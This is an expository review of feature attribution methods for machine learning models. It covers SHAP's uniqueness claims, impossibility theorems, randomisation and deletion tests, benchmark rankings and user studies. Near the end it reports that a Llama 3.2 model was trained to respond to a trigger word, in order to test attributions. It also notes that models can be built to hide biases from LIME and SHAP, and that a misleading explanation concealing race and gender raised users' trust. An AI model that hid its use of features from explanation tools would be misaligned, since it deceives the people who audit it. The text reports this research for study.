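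Sundararajan and Najmi showed with a counterexample that this claim is wrong. Their counterexample is a method that adds the features in one fixed order and credits each with the rise in the score it causes. For an applicant at (1, 1), either income or savings alone is enough for a score of 1. If income always comes first, it gets 1 and savings get 0, while the Shapley values are 0.5 each. The fixed-order method satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency, so it is a second solution.

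van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives another counterexample and proves the theorem with symmetry restored. Few users would object to symmetry, so the mistake does little practical damage to the case for SHAP. It did, however, appear in the paper that most people cite for the theorem.

### Unique, once you have chosen v

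A more serious limit is that the theorem assumes the scores, v, are already fixed. It proves that there is one fair way to divide them, but doesn't specify how to obtain them when features are missing. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the uniqueness result meaningless because each way of removing features produces its own "unique" Shapley values.

The axioms also apply to v, not to the model, so conditional draws can give credit to a feature the model ignores without violating any of them. Sundararajan and Najmi found this happening in data from 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used three of ten features, including body mass index and blood pressure, yet conditional draws also gave credit to the other seven.

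When Sundararajan and Najmi added a tiny amount of noise to the same data, all ten features got identical attributions. With the noise, no two patients had exactly the same value on any feature, so a single value identified the patient. The first feature in an order therefore received all the credit, and each feature comes first in equally many orders. Treating similar values as equal could reduce this effect, but the attributions then depended on how similar the values had to be.

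They prefer to replace missing features with a single baseline, which guarantees that a feature the model ignores gets no credit. They also consider it an advantage that a feature equal to its baseline value gets no credit. A bank explaining a refusal could choose a baseline applicant of the same age, so that the explanation covers only things the applicant can change.

With a single baseline, both SHAP and Integrated Gradients have a uniqueness theorem. Sundararajan and Najmi derive both from results on sharing costs. The two methods have several axioms in common, including symmetry, zero credit for ignored features, and indifference to units such as euros or thousands of euros. They differ in one:

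- *Proportionality* singles out Integrated Gradients. If the score depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the credits must be proportional to the features' values.
- *Demand monotonicity* singles out the Shapley value with a baseline. If raising a feature never lowers the score, raising it must never lower that feature's credit.

The lender's score depends only on x₁ + x₂, and income is twice as large as savings. Proportionality therefore requires a ratio of 2 to 1, as in Integrated Gradients, while SHAP's ratio is 3 to 1. For the lender who scores min(x₁, x₂), Integrated Gradients violates demand monotonicity:

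| Application | Score | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value with baseline (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| (1, 1.5) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The second applicant has more savings and a higher score, but Integrated Gradients cuts the credit for savings from 0.5 to 0. It gives all the credit to whichever feature is the bottleneck. Sundararajan and Najmi don't think either interpretation is obviously better. (Their figures for a similar example, 2.5 and −1.5, don't follow from their own definition, which gives 0.5 each.)

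Since each axiom singles out a different method, no method can satisfy both along with the shared axioms. Both axioms sound reasonable, so choosing between the methods requires another criterion. For images, Integrated Gradients has one practical advantage, which is that its path contains only darker versions of the photograph, while the Shapley value requires scores for images that mix black pixels with original ones.

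Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight path used in Integrated Gradients is the only single path that satisfies symmetry, meaning that it always treats interchangeable features alike. But they acknowledge that an average over several paths, such as the Shapley value, can also satisfy it.

### How the methods are related

Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME produces Shapley values when it uses KernelSHAP's settings, and later noticed that economists had already found an equivalent result. Van Batenburg considers their proof incomplete and gives a complete one. Only Shapley values satisfy all the axioms, so LIME with its usual weights must violate at least one of them. In the opening table, it violates local accuracy.

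Integrated Gradients is the *Aumann–Shapley* rule from economics, which divides a joint cost between its users. Suppose several towns share a waterworks. The rule raises all their demands in proportion, from zero to their actual levels, and charges each town for the units it uses at the average cost of an extra unit during that increase. For a model, the score replaces the cost and the features replace the towns' demands.

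Integrated Gradients is also a limiting case of the Shapley value. Sundararajan and Najmi divide each feature into m equal pieces and treat every piece as a separate player. For a smooth function, the Shapley values approach the Integrated Gradients attributions as m grows. In the lender's case, two pieces each for income and savings are enough, and the credits change from (0.75, 0.25) to (2/3, 1/3).

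Ancona and colleagues found conditions under which several gradient-based methods coincide. They treat DeepLIFT's Rescale rule as backpropagation that replaces each nonlinear unit's slope with Rescale's ratio of differences. A version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead replaces the slope with the unit's output divided by its input. For a ReLU, this ratio is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, the same as the slope. This version of LRP therefore equals gradient × input in any network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs.

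If such a network also has no constant terms, DeepLIFT with a baseline of zeros gives the same result as gradient × input. Integrated Gradients does too, because scaling the whole input up from zero never switches a ReLU on or off, so the slopes stay the same along the path. The lender's network contains the constant 1, which is why gradient × input differs from DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients there.

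Ancona and colleagues found that in other networks DeepLIFT usually approximates Integrated Gradients well, especially in simple models, but that the approximation fails in recurrent networks that multiply signals. Agreement between two of these methods is therefore weak evidence that either is right, since they may be computing almost the same thing.

Saliency measures how sensitive the output is to each input, while the complete methods measure how much each input contributes to the output. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, show that she should put her next euro into the second investment. But if she has 100,000 euros in the first and 1,000 in the second, most of her predicted capital comes from the first, which contributes 105,000 euros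 compared with 10,000 from the second.

### Why guided backpropagation resembles the photograph

The first negative result concerns guided backpropagation, whose sharp pictures may be partial copies of the input. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) gives a mathematical account of this by analysing convolutional networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

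The core of the argument can be explained with one small patch of an image and many random filters. A filter is active when its weights match the patch more than they oppose it. The average of many active filters looks like the patch, even though any one of them may look nothing like it. The backward pass adds up the active filters, each multiplied by the signal that reaches it from the layer above. In saliency, these signals are negative about as often as they are positive, so the filters mostly cancel out and leave noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive signals, so the filters add up to something like the patch. Each filter covers only a small area of the image, so these approximate copies of the patches also appear in the right places.

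The proof shows that a heatmap can contain a clear picture of a dog even if the network can't recognise dogs. It doesn't establish how much of a real heatmap is copied, because a trained network's filters aren't random.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, examine a wider group of methods that modify the backward pass, including guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP. Some of these methods amount to multiplying the signal, layer after layer, by tables of numbers with no negative entries. Such products tend to make all signals alike. Suppose each layer sends two-thirds of a unit's signal to one unit below and one-third to the other:

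| Layers passed | Signal for "dog" | Signal for "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.333, 0.667) |
| 2 | (0.556, 0.444) | (0.444, 0.556) |
| 5 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) |

After five layers, the explanations for "dog" and "cat" are nearly identical, so the later layers, where a network usually separates the classes, have almost no effect on the heatmap's pattern.

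The proof assumes that no entries are negative. Guided backpropagation keeps negative weights and discards only negative signals, so the proof doesn't strictly cover it, but Sixt and colleagues found that it is also insensitive to later layers. DeepLIFT lets negative contributions through and was the only modified method they tested that didn't have this problem.

### Would more income help?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result about SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the two methods with the strongest axioms. The result concerns questions such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score.

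Two hypothetical models use only income, and both score 0 at an income of 0 and 1 at an income of 1. The first rises steadily, while the second rises to 1.2 at an income of 0.8 and then falls. For an applicant with an income of 1, every complete method with a baseline of 0 gives income a credit of 1 in both models, even though more income would raise her score under the first model and lower it under the second.

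The theorem extends this to models with many features, for methods that are also *linear*. In the sense used here, this means that if a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's credit depends only on its own function. Suppose a user has some rule for deciding from the attributions whether the score is rising or falling near an applicant. Let p be the share of correct answers that the rule guarantees for every rising model, and q the share it guarantees for every falling one. Then

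p + q ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves p = q = 0.5, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The same limit applies to rules for deciding whether the model responds to a feature at all.

The proof makes two assumptions. First, the baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about, which is nearly always true. Second, the possible models must include ones that behave either way near the applicant and follow simple bent lines elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models don't, and for them the attributions do reveal the direction.

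The guarantee has to hold for every possible model, and networks trained on real data may behave better than the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues address this possibility with a proof and an experiment. They prove that even for a simple family of one-feature curves with a random coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, changed one feature at a time and compared the outcome with the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images all the methods were close to guessing.

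People draw conclusions that the theorem rules out. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the overall survival results. An attribution of zero doesn't guarantee this, because a feature's effects in different places can cancel out.

The theorem limits how the results of SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be used, but it doesn't show that either method calculates anything incorrectly. In the one-feature example, a credit of 1 correctly accounts for the difference from the baseline. Both methods satisfy the theorem's two axioms, so Sarpong and Commey are describing a different claim when they call the result proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable axioms at once.

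For very small changes, the plain gradient answers the question perfectly. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on altered inputs. Suppose the model's slope never exceeds L and the user wants to detect whether changing one feature by up to δ can move the output by at least ε. With n random trials, the chance of detecting this is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a 92% chance. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so the same task takes about 20,000 runs for ten features. That is too many for routine use on a large model, but a bank could easily check the effect of income alone.

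### When features are correlated

Other impossibility results hold even for much simpler models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to individual features cannot represent some very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for attributions that score groups of features together, and contrasts this with Bilodeau and colleagues' paper, which does not offer a solution that still uses attribution.

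When two features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models can rely on them in opposite orders. For example, a bank's model might rely mainly on income, and a retrained version mainly on savings. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that a ranking that stays the same after retraining must then be wrong about one of the models, unless it leaves the two features unranked. A computer has checked the four-line proof, which assumes that such pairs of models exist and so doesn't apply where the data clearly favour one feature. If the ranking of correlated features changes after retraining, that does not necessarily mean the attribution method is at fault.

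### Credit for irrelevant features

Marques-Silva and Huang argue in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that SHAP can mislead people about which features matter. They consider sets of features whose values are enough to determine the prediction. Such a set is minimal if removing any feature would leave the prediction undetermined. They call a feature irrelevant to the prediction if it belongs to no minimal set, yet the Shapley value of such a feature can be nonzero.

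A small model of interest rates shows how far this can go. High-income borrowers pay 4%. Low-income borrowers pay 7%, or 3% under a subsidised scheme if they have a guarantor. All four types of borrower are equally common, so income and guarantors are independent. Consider a borrower with a high income and a guarantor, who pays 4%:

| Known features | Average rate |
|---|---|
| neither | 4.5% |
| income only | 4% |
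| guarantor only | 3.5% |
| both | 4% |

Her income alone fixes her rate at 4%, and the guarantor doesn't affect it. But adding income first lowers the expected rate by 0.5 points, and adding it second raises the expected rate by 0.5, so its Shapley value is 0. The guarantor's value is −0.5, the entire difference between her rate and the average. Conditional and independent draws give the same result here, so switching between them wouldn't help.

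NeurIPS, which had published Lundberg and Lee's paper, rejected this one in 2023. Its authors disclose this and recommend reading the public reviews. The example above can be checked with arithmetic, so the disagreement is about what it means. A defender of SHAP can reply that the Shapley value averages how the expected rate changes as the features become known, and was never meant to measure relevance in this sense. A guarantor does lower the expected rate for someone whose income is unknown.

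That reply defends the mathematics but not the way people usually read the numbers. If the bank told this borrower that her guarantor had reduced her rate by half a point and her income had no effect, she might try to keep the guarantor. But running the model once without the guarantor would show that her rate stays at 4%.

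## Controlled tests of faithfulness

To test whether an attribution method is faithful, researchers set up experiments in which they know roughly how a faithful attribution should behave. Three designs are common:

- *Randomisation:* replace the weights a network has learned with random numbers. The attributions should change, because the network has lost what it learned.
- *Deletion:* remove the features that a method ranks highest. The prediction should change more than it would after the removal of other features.
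- *Known answers:* build data or a model for which the researcher already knows what each feature contributes. The attributions should match.

A method can do well under one test design and badly under another. Guided backpropagation fails the best-known randomisation test but comes first on a set of images with known answers. In deletion tests, it comes second or last out of 17 methods, depending on how the researchers delete the pixels.

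### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) begins with edge detectors, simple programs that outline the objects in a photograph without using any model. Their output looks much like some published heatmaps. A heatmap that merely outlines a bird may convince a viewer, but it contains no information about the network.

In "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps", Adebayo and colleagues ran their main test on Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They randomised its weights in 17 steps, working from the output back to the input, and computed new heatmaps after each step. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. They repeated the tests on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits or items of clothing.

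They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it got more than 95% of them right, which it could do only by memorising them. On new images it did no better than chance. They argue that if an explanation of CT scans stayed the same after the diagnoses were shuffled, it could not have explained anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
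|---|---|---|
| Saliency | the heatmap changes | the heatmap changes substantially |
| Guided backpropagation | the heatmap hardly changes, even when every weight is random | the heatmap changes, but most of the digit still gets positive scores |
| Integrated Gradients | the signs change almost at once, but the object stays visible | the signs change, but the digit stays visible |

The result for Integrated Gradients depends on whether the attributions keep their signs. Adebayo and colleagues ranked the pixels by attribution before and after randomising the network's layers, and compared the two orders with a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for unrelated orders. With the signs, the correlation fell to about zero as soon as they had randomised the top layers, but it stayed well above zero without them. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by each pixel's difference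 from the baseline, so a black background stays blank and the object's shape remains visible whatever the network has learned.

Grad-CAM passed both tests. Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME, SHAP or DeepLIFT, but *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found that DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP are sensitive to random weights. It also suggests that methods may show this sensitivity simply because random weights make a network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier.

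### Objections to the randomisation test

A heatmap that stays the same after a network's weights are randomised may still be faithful. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so even a random network responds mainly to it. A faithful heatmap would then highlight the digit both before and after randomisation.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed tasks that avoid this. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digit images, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Saliency and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks, but highlighted the two photographs alike for a random network.

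Guided backpropagation therefore passes on these tasks. It can't be a pure edge detector, since an edge detector would have outlined the baboon as well as the espresso. The evidence is mainly example heatmaps, and it doesn't change the original result for ordinary photographs with one central object, where a developer still couldn't use guided backpropagation to tell a trained network from a random one.

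Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way the test measures change. One of its measures is the structural similarity index, which compares two heatmaps A and B patch by patch:

similarity = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the scores in a patch, σ_AB is the covariance of the two heatmaps, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the heatmaps vary independently, σ_AB is zero and the second factor is close to zero. A useless method that returned a new random heatmap each time would therefore get an almost perfect result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may explain part of saliency's good result.

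Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap should often stay partly the same when a network's weights are randomised. When only the top layers are randomised, the lower layers still detect the same patterns. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no layer above them can depend on it, so the lake should get a low score both before and after randomisation.

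Strong signals from lower layers also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of units is at least three times as active as another group of the same size, and the more active group's total contribution to a random unit above is positive. By the theorem, the less active group then has at most about a 10% chance of contributing more to that unit.

Some networks contain *skip connections*, which copy signals past a layer. In one such network, randomising a single layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so the heatmaps should have stayed similar too.

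These arguments about surviving signals apply only to partly random networks, so they don't explain why guided backpropagation's heatmaps hardly changed after Adebayo and colleagues randomised every layer. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a check of whether randomisation has any effect, but not as a way to rank methods. Binder helped invent LRP, which does poorly on the test, but anyone can check the noise argument from the formula.

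*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposes two repairs to MPRT. *Smooth MPRT* averages over many samples to reduce the influence of noise. *Efficient MPRT* randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes, so it needs no similarity index. The paper reports that both repairs make the test more reliable. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber et al., 2024) presents the same two repairs. Neither repair changes the images, so the problem that Yona and Greenfeld found with single-object pictures remains.

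### Deleting important features

A deletion test alters the input without changing the network. The researcher ranks the pixels by attribution, progressively replaces the highest-ranked ones with uninformative values, and records how quickly the network's score falls. The faster it falls, the better the method has identified the pixels the network relies on.

Binder and colleagues ran such a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each method, they took the 30 patches with the highest average attribution and replaced them one after another with patches from a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation did clearly better than saliency and Integrated Gradients, the opposite of the randomisation test's result.

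The weakness, as Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017, is that an altered image may be unlike anything the network was trained on. Blurring keeps the colours natural but removes the texture, while black patches add sharp edges. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that different replacements give different results.

Deletion tests also have a problem with features that can substitute for each other. If an applicant has an income of 1 and savings of 1, the lender's score stays at 1 when only one is removed. The test therefore doesn't reward a method for correctly crediting both features until both are removed.

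Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, measured how much such choices matter. They compared 17 methods on photographs and other images, three-dimensional scans and *point clouds*, which describe an object's surface as a set of points in space. They used three datasets and three networks for each kind of data. Of their 20 metrics, 11 concern faithfulness, and three of these show the problem well:

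- *Pixel flipping* replaces the highest-ranked pixels first and records how the score falls.
- *Insertion* starts from an image without the original pixels, restores the highest-ranked ones first and records how the score rises.
- *ROAD* (Remove and Debias) fills each gap with values estimated from the surrounding pixels, so that the shape of the gap gives less away.

For images, the methods ranked as follows out of 17, where 1 is best:

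| Method | Pixel flipping | Insertion | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 9 | 15 | 13 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 | 10 | 17 |
| LIME | 17 | 17 | 10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| KernelSHAP | 15 | 16 | 11 |
| DeepSHAP | 5 | 2 | 9 |

Guided backpropagation scores far above LIME on pixel flipping, but on ROAD it ranks last and LIME ranks tenth. A researcher who reports only one metric can therefore make several of these methods look good or bad without doing anything wrong.

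Klein and colleagues tested whether the metrics for faithfulness, robustness and complexity agree about a method more than random ranks would. They usually did for KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for DeepLIFT. The metrics mostly agreed that KernelSHAP ranked poorly, and its median rank for faithfulness on images was 15.

The rankings also depend on the type of data. On images, LIME's average rank for faithfulness was 14.7 out of 17. On point clouds it was 5.2 out of 14, the best of any method, with guided backpropagation just behind at 5.3. Klein and colleagues explain that LIME and KernelSHAP must first divide an image into patches, and a poor division spoils the result. They advise against using either method on images or scans.

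They recommend Expected Gradients, the version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, as a first choice. The evidence for this is stronger for images than for point clouds, where the method's average rank for faithfulness was only 8.0 out of 14. They also chose each method's settings by looking at heatmaps, although they found that the top five methods still did well under other reasonable settings. Because they report ranks, first place shows only that a method did better than the others, not that it is faithful.

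### Images with known answers

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, avoided deletion by making their own images. They placed simple shapes on a textured background and calculated the correct output from the shapes by a fixed rule, so they knew how much each shape should matter. The first dataset used a background of straight lines, the second used a single wood texture, and the third drew on 5,640 textures. They trained the same convolutional network on each dataset, with nearly perfect results, and compared 13 methods.

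They scored the heatmaps in two ways. The *earth mover's distance* is the least work needed to turn a heatmap into the correct one, with 0 as a perfect result. The other measure is the overlap between the two, with 1 as perfect. On the third dataset, they got these averages:

| Method | Distance (lower is better) | Overlap (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.019 | 0.245 |
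| Integrated Gradients | 0.030 | 0.144 |
| Saliency | 0.030 | 0.119 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.032 | 0.143 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.281 | 0.041 |
| LIME | 0.394 | 0.015 |

Guided backpropagation had the lowest distance on all three datasets, tied with LRP on the second. Its overlap ranked only seventh on the first dataset, because bright lines in the background left noise in the heatmap. Its best overlap was 0.245, far below 1.

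Edge copying alone can't explain these results for guided backpropagation, because textures have edges too. But the study didn't include an edge detector for comparison, so it is unclear how much edge copying helped.

LIME and KernelSHAP did badly on all three datasets. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute this to the altered copies that both methods rely on. When every training image has the same background, a copy with a patch missing is very different from the images the network was trained on. KernelSHAP's overlap rose from 0.017 to 0.041 between the second and third datasets, which fits this explanation. But the researchers ran every method with its default settings, and better patches might have helped LIME and KernelSHAP considerably.

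The researchers said they aimed to identify methods with low fidelity so that others could stop using them. Tests on one type of network and a few simple shapes provide limited evidence for rejecting a method. Another limitation is that the researchers knew the rule that produced the labels but not the rule the network had learned. A network can be almost perfectly accurate and still use a shortcut, in which case a faithful heatmap would differ from the one treated as correct.

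### Networks built by hand

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, closed this gap by setting the weights of small networks themselves. Each network has one simple behaviour, in the way that a software engineer writes a separate test for each function of a program. They ran the Captum versions of several methods on 1,000 test cases per network and repeated this five times. The table gives the average squared error for four of the networks:

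| What the network does | DeepLIFT | Integrated Gradients | LIME | KernelSHAP | Shapley value sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adds up weighted features | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| changes a feature's weight depending on another feature | 0 | 0 | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.073 |
| lets one feature cancel another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.179 | 0.470 | 0.055 |
| checks whether all features are true | 0 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.355 | 0.010 |

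In this test, LIME fits its surrogate by ordinary regression, without a penalty. *Shapley value sampling* is an older estimator that adds features in random orders. It estimates the same quantity as KernelSHAP, so the large gap between their results must come mostly from estimation error. A poor benchmark result for "SHAP" may therefore mean that the estimator had too few samples.

The cancelling features are the hardest case for DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. Lee and colleagues give the example of a patient with a normal temperature who has just taken a drug against fever. The normal reading would usually lower the predicted risk, but the drug makes it uninformative. In the hand-built network, the cancellation switches a ReLU off, and neither feature gets any credit. When Lee and colleagues trained a network on the same task, the errors of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients fell to about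 0.06, perhaps because training spread the cancellation over many units.

The benchmark also revealed a fault in Captum's version of DeepLIFT. Shrikumar and colleagues had recommended explaining the scores that go into a softmax and then adjusting the result, but Captum made the adjustment only when the user explained the probabilities that come out. On a network where some features can't affect the probabilities, the error was 62.9, and it fell to 0 when Lee and colleagues followed the original recommendation. A bad test result may therefore come from the software rather than the method.

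In a test on images, convolutional networks learned to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. When the backgrounds gave no clue to the shape, about 94% of DeepLIFT's attribution and 95% of Integrated Gradients' fell on the shape. When certain backgrounds usually appeared with certain shapes, the share fell to about half for both methods. A developer would want the attributions to show this shift, because the network had learned to use the background.

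The results for text were very different. Lee and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. They then measured what share of the attribution went to that word:

| Method | Share on the trigger word |
|---|---|
| Deleting one word at a time | 1.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.367 |
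| KernelSHAP | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.040 |

These figures are for the version of the model that responded to the trigger more reliably. With the other version, no method exceeded 0.08. Integrated Gradients probably did badly because its path runs from a blank token to a real one, and the points in between don't correspond to any word. Simple deletion had an advantage because a single word determined the response. It would do worse on a prompt where either of two words could trigger the response.

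Even a hand-built network doesn't settle what the true attribution is. Lee and colleagues mostly worked it out by setting features to a baseline value, usually 0. For the lender's application (1, 0.5), removing each feature in turn gives credits of (0.5, 0), but adding each to the baseline gives (1, 0.5). The choice affects which method wins:

| Method | Squared error if removal is the truth | Squared error if addition is the truth |
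|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.028 | 0.111 |
| SHAP | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients | 0.069 | 0.069 |

Tests with known answers are most convincing when every reasonable definition of importance gives the same answer, as with a weighted sum or a background that the network ignores. These cases are also the easiest for most methods.

### When the methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) finds that explainability methods often disagree about the same prediction, and that practitioners often resolve the conflict with ad hoc rules of thumb. In one part of the study, participants saw explanations from six methods for predictions based on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants and whether they reoffend.

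How much two methods disagree depends on the measure. Suppose one method ranks an applicant's debts, income and time in the job as the top three features, in that order, and another ranks debts, savings and income. They share two of the three features, so their *feature agreement* is 2/3. Only debts have the same position in both lists, so their *rank agreement* is 1/3. *Sign agreement* counts only the shared features to which both methods give the same sign.

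LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on ImageNet photographs, with a feature agreement of 0.95, a sign agreement of 0.92 and a rank agreement of 0.85. This is expected, since both fit a linear surrogate to copies of the photograph with some patches missing. But methods that share a weakness can agree on a wrong answer, and Klein and colleagues placed both near the bottom for faithfulness on images. Developers can also build models whose bias both LIME and SHAP miss.

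Two methods can also give different results without either being wrong. Saliency measures how sensitive the output is to each input, while Integrated Gradients measures how much each input contributes to the output. They differ on the lender's application (1, 0.5) for this reason, so taking a vote between them wouldn't resolve the difference.

### Does any of the six win?

None of the six wins consistently. The table brings together the main results for each:

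| Method | Random weights: Adebayo and colleagues | Blurred patches: Binder and colleagues | Images, range of ranks on the three metrics, out of 17: Klein and colleagues | Distance on three datasets, rank out of 13: Miró-Nicolau and colleagues | Hand-built networks explained without error, out of 7: Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | passes | behind guided backpropagation | 9–15 | 4, 5, 4 | – |
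| Guided backpropagation | fails | ahead of saliency and Integrated Gradients | 2–17 | 1, 1, 1 | – |
| LIME | – | – | 10–17 | 11, 11, 12 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | mixed | behind guided backpropagation | 5–12 | 3, 4, 3 | 6 |
| DeepLIFT | – | – | 6–14 | 5, 3, 5 | 5, or 6 with the fault corrected |
| SHAP | – | – | KernelSHAP 11–16, DeepSHAP 2–9 | KernelSHAP 10, 6, 8 | KernelSHAP 3 |

A dash means the study didn't test the method. The last column covers networks for tabular data and counts an error as zero if it rounds to 0.000.

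Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT have the most consistent results. Neither ranks near the bottom on images, and both are exact on most of the hand-built networks. However, both struggle when features cancel each other out, and Integrated Gradients came last on text. Guided backpropagation has the least consistent results. It does well enough in some tests that it is hard to dismiss as an edge detector, but other methods are safer for checking whether a network has learned anything.

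SHAP's versions perform too differently to be judged as one method. On images, DeepSHAP is among the best methods and KernelSHAP among the worst.

Surveys mention LIME and SHAP more reliably than the other methods, yet LIME and KernelSHAP perform worst of the group in tests on images. This matters less in practice because applied researchers seldom use them on images. They mostly use SHAP, the most popular method, on tabular data, often with models built from decision trees. The benchmarks here all test neural networks and none includes TreeSHAP, so they provide no direct evidence about SHAP's most common use.

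Klein and colleagues recommended Expected Gradients, a method that none of the 18 earlier evaluations of attribution methods they looked at had tested.

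## Experiments with human users

Few XAI papers report testing an explanation on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 XAI papers. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. Three people scored each of the 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the other 237 had tested an explanation method on people. Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the 18,254.

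The true share is probably several times higher. Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers and counted the rest as having no human evaluation. Their search phrases didn't include "user study", a common name for such an experiment. The abstract of *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* by Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024), for example, contains "user study" but none of the search phrases. The search also left out reviews, workshop papers and work not in English. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier review by Nauta and others, in which a fifth of 300 papers from leading AI conferences had an evaluation with users.

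They reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. They also found weaknesses in the 128 papers that did involve people. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, many recruited students instead of the intended users, and some only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable.

### What health researchers test

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found 82 user studies in health care alone, another sign that a count of 128 is too low for the whole field. The review included only peer-reviewed studies that used a real AI model and participants with relevant knowledge.

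SHAP was tested most often, in 17 papers, followed by Grad-CAM in 7. (The review's table of methods lists 23 papers under SHAP, so the exact count is uncertain.) Applied researchers in medicine also use these two methods most. DeepLIFT appears in two papers, and LIME has no entry of its own. Only four of the 82 papers compared several explanation methods, so the review can't show which method serves doctors best.

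The studies had 34.5 participants on average, but about half of the purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer. Fifty of the 82 were about decision support. According to Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, XAI evaluations mostly measure understanding, trust and performance. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### Liking an explanation

The easiest experiment is to show people an explanation and ask for their opinion. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read heartbeat reports that combined SHAP with text from a language model. Eleven agreed that the reports increased trust in the prediction, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The experiment did not measure whether the reports helped the cardiologists read heartbeats more accurately.

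*Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* has a larger sample of 156 nurses, 82 of whom regularly looked at SHAP explanations of their schedules. Nurses who looked more often were more satisfied (correlation of 0.46), but this may be because satisfied nurses were more willing to look. The study didn't test whether anyone understood the explanations.

A misleading explanation can also raise trust in a model. Labarta and colleagues describe an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani with a model that used race and gender to make bail decisions. The explanation left out race and gender and listed acceptable features instead, such as earlier time in jail. The 41 participants were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model with this explanation than without it. The explanation came from a different kind of method, but LIME and SHAP can be manipulated in similar ways.

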